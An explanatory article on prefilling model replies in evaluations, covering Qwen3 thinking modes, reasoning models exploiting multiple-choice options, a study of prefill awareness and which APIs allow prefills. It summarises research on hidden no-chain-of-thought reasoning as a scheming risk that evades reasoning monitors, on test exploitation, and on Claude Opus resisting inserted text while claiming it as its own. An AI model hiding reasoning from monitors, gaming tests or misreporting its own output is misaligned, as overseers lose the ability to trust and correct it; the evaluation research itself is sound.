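Reasoning models usually write their reasoning in a separate block before the reply, between opening and closing markers. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can answer with or without this reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that developers can prevent thinking by having the chat template insert an empty block, so that the model continues as though it had already finished thinking.

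Starting the reply with an empty thinking block is itself a prefill, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes it as one. Unlike "my answer is: ", this opening appeared many times in the replies Qwen used to train the models.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores in both modes for two large models. AIME, which requires a number, is included for comparison.

| Benchmark | 235B, thinking | 235B, off | 32B, thinking | 32B, off |
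|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 85.7 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 89.6 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 71.1 | 62.9 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| MLogiQA (logic, ten languages) | 77.1 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 85.7 | 40.1 | 81.4 | 31.0 |

Thinking adds 3.5 to 5.2 points on the two broad knowledge tests, 8.2 to 13.8 on graduate science and logic, and more than 45 on competition mathematics.

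The models in the "off" columns could still reason in their replies before answering, since an empty thinking block doesn't prevent this and both modes allowed at least 32,768 tokens of output. Qwen3-32B scored 88.6 on MATH-500 with thinking off, which it could hardly have done without writing out some steps. Lei and colleagues found visible reasoning in 99.9 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's open-ended replies with its thinking mode disabled. The accuracy gap between thinking first and giving a letter immediately is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

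To get an immediate letter from Qwen3, an evaluator needs to prefill an empty thinking block and then an answer cue. With the cue alone, the evaluator may score the position where the model would normally produce a thinking marker. A similar mistake left gpt-oss with almost no probability on the answer labels.

Thinking doesn't help every model. In a pilot on 100 Turkish questions, *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) compared direct and thinking modes on ten models. Thinking raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points for seven models and lowered it for three. Three small models ran out of tokens before answering on 48 to 80 questions each. Forcing an immediate letter would have avoided this. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

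### A prefill placed after the reasoning

A prefill can also come after the model has finished reasoning, mainly to make the final choice easy to extract. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes this method because the scores of reasoning models depended heavily on how a program extracted their answers. After the model reasons, the evaluator makes a second call with reasoning mode off, supplying the original prompt, the reasoning and the prefix "Answer:", and the model writes a short final answer.

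The cue may be identical in the two cases, but the probabilities mean different things. Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a passage of reasoning and $a$ an answer letter. A prefill before any reasoning gives $P(a \mid q, \text{cue})$. A prefill after reasoning gives $P(a \mid q, r, \text{cue})$ for the one passage that the model happened to write. The chance that the model reaches $a$ by reasoning is an average over all the passages it might have written:

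$$P_{\text{reasoned}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r, \text{cue})$$

The immediate probability need not equal this average. The probability read after a single reasoning passage is also a poor measure of confidence, as it was for judges that reason before a verdict. By then the passage has already settled the choice, even if half of the model's other attempts would have ended differently. To measure calibration, an evaluator needs to sample several passages and count the answers.

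Inserting text partway through a model's reasoning is an intermediate case between forcing an immediate answer and letting the model finish. When Qwen3 reaches a limit on its thinking, the software can add a sentence, worded as the model's own, saying that time is short and it must answer now, and then close the thinking block. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the model then answers from its unfinished reasoning, although Qwen didn't specifically train it to do so. A score measured this way depends on the limit as well as the model.

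### When the immediate answer is the right measure

Safety researchers want to know how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, because people who monitor that reasoning would miss anything left unwritten. Letting the model reason in writing before it answers would spoil this measurement. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, calls this ability a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' aims. He uses immediate answers to easy mathematics problems as a proxy for it. He summarizes the results as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

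A related post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, describes such a test. The evaluator told the model to reply with just a number and no reasoning. For Anthropic's models, the evaluator also prefilled the reply with "Answer:". For models that don't accept a prefill, the evaluator put the same word at the end of the user's message, so the model still had to start its own reply. Comparisons between the two groups of models therefore involve different set-ups.

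The post also tests whether models benefit from extra text that contains no reasoning. After the problem, the prompt includes either a count from 1 to some number or a repeat of the problem. Recent models did better at mathematics with these additions. The extra text doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps a model can compute before answering, so the benefit must come from computing more in parallel. An immediate score depends slightly on how much text surrounds the question, so evaluators should hold that text constant.

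Scoring an immediate answer is also right if the finished product will answer immediately, as in software that reads a label from a single pass to save time. Ariel and colleagues showed how a mismatch between test and product can reduce accuracy, using a hypothetical team that could run chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and chose those with the largest measured gains. If the team would request answers when not using chain-of-thought but ranked its models by forced answers, it lost 13.08 more points per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had ranked them by requested answers.

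### Reasoning about the options

A model that scores higher with reasoning may not know the subject better, because the correct answer is among the options and the model can use them in its reasoning. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. The models either saw the options while reasoning or saw only the question and had to produce the answer themselves. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options.

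Lucky guesses explain part of that gap. Raman and colleagues subtract their expected contribution and call the remainder exploitation. If $A_{\text{options}}$ is accuracy with the options, $A_{\text{free}}$ is accuracy without them and $k$ is the number of options, then

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

A model that solves 60 per cent of four-option questions without seeing the options would reach 70 per cent by guessing on the rest. If it scores 90 per cent with the options, $E$ is the excess over 70 per cent, or 20 points. $E$ was positive for nearly every model and generally larger for reasoning models.

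Working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option, an innocent use of the options, explained only about 23 per cent of the cases that reasoning models got right with the options and wrong without them. Models could also get some answers from the options alone. With the question hidden, Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance, and the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest non-reasoning one. Reasoning models led by 12.63 points on this test, and by 5.29 when "none of the above" replaced one option, which was the correct one in a quarter of cases. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also hides the question, and instructs the model to use any strategy it needs.

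"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some of this, since substituting each option into an equation is sound mathematics. But people seldom supply the options in real use. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which multiple-choice requests made up 7.2 per cent of the tasks users gave a chatbot. The gap may also come partly from the marking. A free answer had to match the reference answer under fixed rules, so a correct answer in different words could count as wrong.

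In their remedy, the model first reasons about the question without seeing the options, then receives them and must choose a letter at once after a prefill-like cue. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when all the reasoning came before the options. To read the letter, they tried "Answer:" followed by either a space or a line break, and kept whichever gave the correct letter more probability. This slightly favours the single-letter scores, which biases the results against their finding of exploitation.

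The study does not include the set-up that most prefilled tests use, in which the model sees the question and options together and must give a letter immediately. A model answering this way can't eliminate options in writing, so it should benefit less from clues in them. It may still benefit somewhat, because earlier work cited in the study found that models scored well above chance when they saw only the options and had to answer without reasoning. An evaluator can measure the effect of these clues on a given test by deleting the questions, keeping the prefill and checking how far the score stays above chance.

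## Whether models accept the prefilled words as their own, and which models allow them

A prefill works only if the model continues the inserted words as though it had written them. Some recent models can tell, at least when asked, that they did not write the prefilled words, but the evidence comes from prefills quite unlike "my answer is: ". Developers of many of the newest commercial models no longer let customers prefill a reply, so in practice the question does not arise for those models.

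### Testing for prefill awareness

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own output from text that someone else inserted or edited. The researchers needed prefills that a model would not reject simply for being harmful or out of character, so they had GPT-5 write everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and excluded questions with a correct answer. This gave 1,527 questions, each worded seven ways. A question counted for a model only if it chose the same option all seven times, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did on 652 questions.

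The researchers then used three kinds of prefill to insert text arguing for one of the two options. A thinking prefill was the start of the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence. A direct prefill was roughly the first 25 words of its reply, also cut off. A past-turn prefill was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

They measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether all of its earlier text was its own. They measured resistance separately, with a judge model that checked whether the final answer departed from the position in the prefill. These are Claude Opus 4.5's results for prefills that opposed its usual choice, in per cent:

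| Prefill | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Direct | 35 | 28 | 12 |
| Past turn | 9 | 4 | 28 |

Opus never flagged a conversation that contained only its own text. Its detection rates are low estimates because it had to answer immediately. It flagged 95 per cent of thinking prefills when asked the most helpful version of the question.

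The last column matters more for measurement. In one example, Opus normally preferred a weekend in the countryside, but the direct prefill praised a weekend in the city. Opus completed the sentence, praised the city for another paragraph, and then chose the countryside. When asked, it said all the text was its own. An evaluator who scores the text just after such a prefill could therefore record their own view instead of the model's, which appears at the end of the reply.

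Not every reversal was this quiet. A judge model found a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 62.6 per cent of Opus's 596 resisting replies, and no acknowledgement of the earlier position in 40.3 per cent. (The judge's instructions made these labels mutually exclusive, but they add up to more than 100, so it sometimes applied both.)

Four of the eight models almost never flagged a prefill: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. The last three have open weights, like most models that evaluators prefill in multiple-choice tests.

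### Style affects detection, and preference affects resistance

A prefill that opposes a model's view may also be written in a style unlike the model's. To separate the effects of viewpoint and style, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the prefills in those models' own styles without changing the arguments. They also compared prefills that opposed the original model's usual choice with prefills that supported it.

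The effects are reported as odds ratios. If a probability is $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1 means no effect, while a ratio of 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 10 per cent to about 34 per cent.

| Model | Detection, foreign style | Detection, opposed view | Resistance, foreign style | Resistance, opposed view |
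|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

For the three Claude models, style affected detection much more than the position did. The opposite was true for Gemini 3 Flash. Resistance depended mainly on the position in all eight models, including those that hardly ever detected anything. Style had a small effect on Opus's resistance, but this disappeared in a second analysis that accounted for some questions provoking more resistance than others.

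Imitating the model's style made prefills much harder to detect. When the writer of the prefills had five of Opus's replies to imitate, Opus's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0. Gemma 3 27B, which normally detected almost nothing, flagged 95.7 per cent of prefills written in cute internet spelling. Some cues had little to do with authorship. Opus's explanations for flagging thinking prefills cited unusual structure 97 per cent of the time, mostly the visible marker around the reasoning. For direct prefills, they occasionally cited missing spaces. Incorrect spacing splits the tokens badly, and it may also help the model detect that the text isn't its own.

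Opus also resisted prefills more when it had chosen an option more consistently beforehand, while its detection of them stayed flat. A prefill that favors one answer would therefore distort a test most on questions where the model is least sure.

### A neutral stem is a different case

Every prefill in the preference benchmark argued for an option, unlike the neutral stem "The answer is". The study used a similar phrase, "The answer is clearly", only in a preliminary check of whether each service would continue an unfinished sentence. It didn't measure how often models detect or resist a stem like this, so the rates above are not estimates for multiple-choice prefills.

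A neutral stem should cause less trouble because it gives the model no position to reverse, and preference drove the resistance. It also has few words that could reveal a foreign style, although even a short opening may look odd if the model never starts that way. A model that rejected the stem would probably write something other than a label, which would lower the validity rate and option mass. Ministral-8B's validity rate on Social IQa did fall when Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled its reply, but nobody has shown that awareness of the prefill caused the drop.

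A second test by Wang and colleagues is a little closer to an exam. It used 331 questions about the model's own values and everyday morality, some with a fairly obvious answer, such as whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school. With thinking prefills, Opus's resistance rose to 86.8 per cent, but its detection of them was close to chance. It usually treated the inserted argument as its own mistake and corrected it.

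Models also rarely mention unprompted that their replies have been changed. When the researchers replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change. In an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same team had likewise found that the ability to recognize prefilled text was shallow and inconsistent across models.

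With a chat template, EleutherAI's harness by default formats solved examples as earlier exchanges, so each answer letter appears as a past reply that the model didn't write. These replies resemble past-turn prefills, the kind that Opus flagged least often. Since the letters are correct, a capable model would seldom have reason to disagree with them.

### Which services still allow a prefill

Anthropic once recommended prefilling as a way to skip preambles and enforce formats, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. It later added that prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before replying. On the same page, it warned that a prefill ending in a space would return an error. All ten of Cappelletti and colleagues' prefills end in a space, so an evaluator would have had to remove it for Claude, leaving the model to produce the space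 along with the letter.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a request that ends in a partial assistant message returns an error starting with Claude 4.6. Anthropic explains that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Earlier models still accept prefills, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is still listed as a current model. Developers can still place assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so they can use solved examples as a cue.

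For classification, Anthropic suggests either structured outputs, which restrict a reply to a given format, or a tool with a field that accepts only the valid labels. The tool option has since become less dependable. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says developers can no longer turn off that model's thinking or force it to call a tool, though they can still require any tool call it makes to match the format exactly.

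Google tells developers who move to Gemini 4 to remove prefilled model turns from their requests. The lowest thinking setting, "minimal", also returns an error on those models. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, even where the setting existed it did not guarantee an immediate answer, because the model might still reason briefly on complex tasks.

OpenAI's position is less well documented. In *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user says that the API always opens a new assistant message, so the model may continue the earlier text or start again. This is not an official statement. OpenAI does offer structured outputs, and its *Migrate to the Responses API* describes how to request them.

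Whether an open-weight model can be prefilled depends on who runs it. Evaluators who run the model locally control all the text it receives, so they can always add a prefill. The popular open-source program llama.cpp supports this directly, through a feature that matteoserva (2025) contributed in *Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API*. Not all hosting companies offer it. In an undated request, *Ability to continue last message in /chat/completions / prefill response*, a customer of the host Nebius asked for prefilling because the company's chat interface lacked it.

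Wang and colleagues tested whether models continue prefilled text by sending three unfinished sentences to 75 combinations of model and provider, including open and closed models. Only 23 continued all three. The others restarted or repeated the text at least once, so a prefill can fail even when the request returns no error.

To compute a restricted first-token score, an evaluator needs the labels' probabilities as well as a working prefill. EleutherAI's harness can't run probability-scored tasks through chat interfaces.

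### What structured output does instead

Structured output usually relies on constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out which tokens the required format allows and gives all the others a probability of zero. If the format allows only the labels in $\mathcal{A}$, the probabilities become

$$P_{\text{masked}}(t \mid c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid c)}{\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \mid c)} & \text{if } t \in \mathcal{A} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

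The mask guarantees a valid label but gives the model no cue, because it acts only after the model has computed its probabilities and doesn't change the text before the scored position. A prefill changes that text, which changes the probabilities.

With greedy decoding and single-token labels, masking the first token of a reply therefore selects the same label as the restricted first-token method without a prefill, and it has the same fault. In the planet example, the mask would remove "The" and return the article "A", giving a validity rate of 100 per cent and a wrong answer. If the service returns only the label, the evaluator can't see how much probability the mask discarded.

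In practice, the format often supplies a cue. If it requires an object that begins `{"answer": "`, with a label next, the mask forces the model to produce those characters first, and they then precede the label much like a neutral prefill. A field for an explanation before the answer would let the model reason first. Two evaluators who both report "structured output" may therefore have run quite different tests. In Ahnert and colleagues' study of simulated survey respondents, filling in a fixed template gave far more consistent predictions than the prefill "My answer is", which suggests that the difference can be large.

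The guarantee also applies only when the model produces a reply. Anthropic notes that safety classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 can decline a request, in which case the evaluator gets a refusal notice instead of a label and has to decide how to count it.

### Comparing open and closed models

An evaluator might prefill an open model and read its letter probabilities, but score a closed model from its written replies. The open model then must answer immediately and can't decline, while the closed model may reason first, decline, or lose marks when a program misreads its reply. Any of these differences could cause a gap between their scores.

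The effect can be as large as the score differences people use to rank models. Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's scores on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond by 5 to 14 points, so testing the same model once with thinking and once without could produce a gap of that size. The gap would probably be larger if the model had to answer immediately with a letter in the run without thinking.

A better comparison scores the open model from its text as well. Let $C_{\text{text}}$ be the closed model's score, and let $O_{\text{text}}$ and $O_{\text{prefill}}$ be the open model's scores under the two methods. Then

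$$C_{\text{text}} - O_{\text{prefill}} = (C_{\text{text}} - O_{\text{text}}) + (O_{\text{text}} - O_{\text{prefill}})$$

When a closed model is scored from its text and an open model is scored with a prefill, the gap between their scores combines the difference between the models with the effect of changing the method. If the closed model scores 90, and the open one scores 80 with a prefill and 87 from its text, then 7 of the 10 points come from the method. The evaluator shouldn't apply that 7-point correction to another open model, because the effect of a prefill varies so much between models.

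The first bracket is fair only if both models get the same question, output format and refusal rule, and a similar allowance for reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 can't run with thinking disabled, so the open model should have thinking on too.

A comparison of immediate answers must exclude closed models that always reason before answering or that reject prefills. It can still include some older closed models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. An evaluator could prefill Haiku's reply, generate only the next few characters and check for a letter, without needing any probabilities. The result approximates full-vocabulary accuracy, so it should be compared with an open model's full-vocabulary accuracy under the same prefill. The open model's restricted score would include credit for letters it would not have written next.
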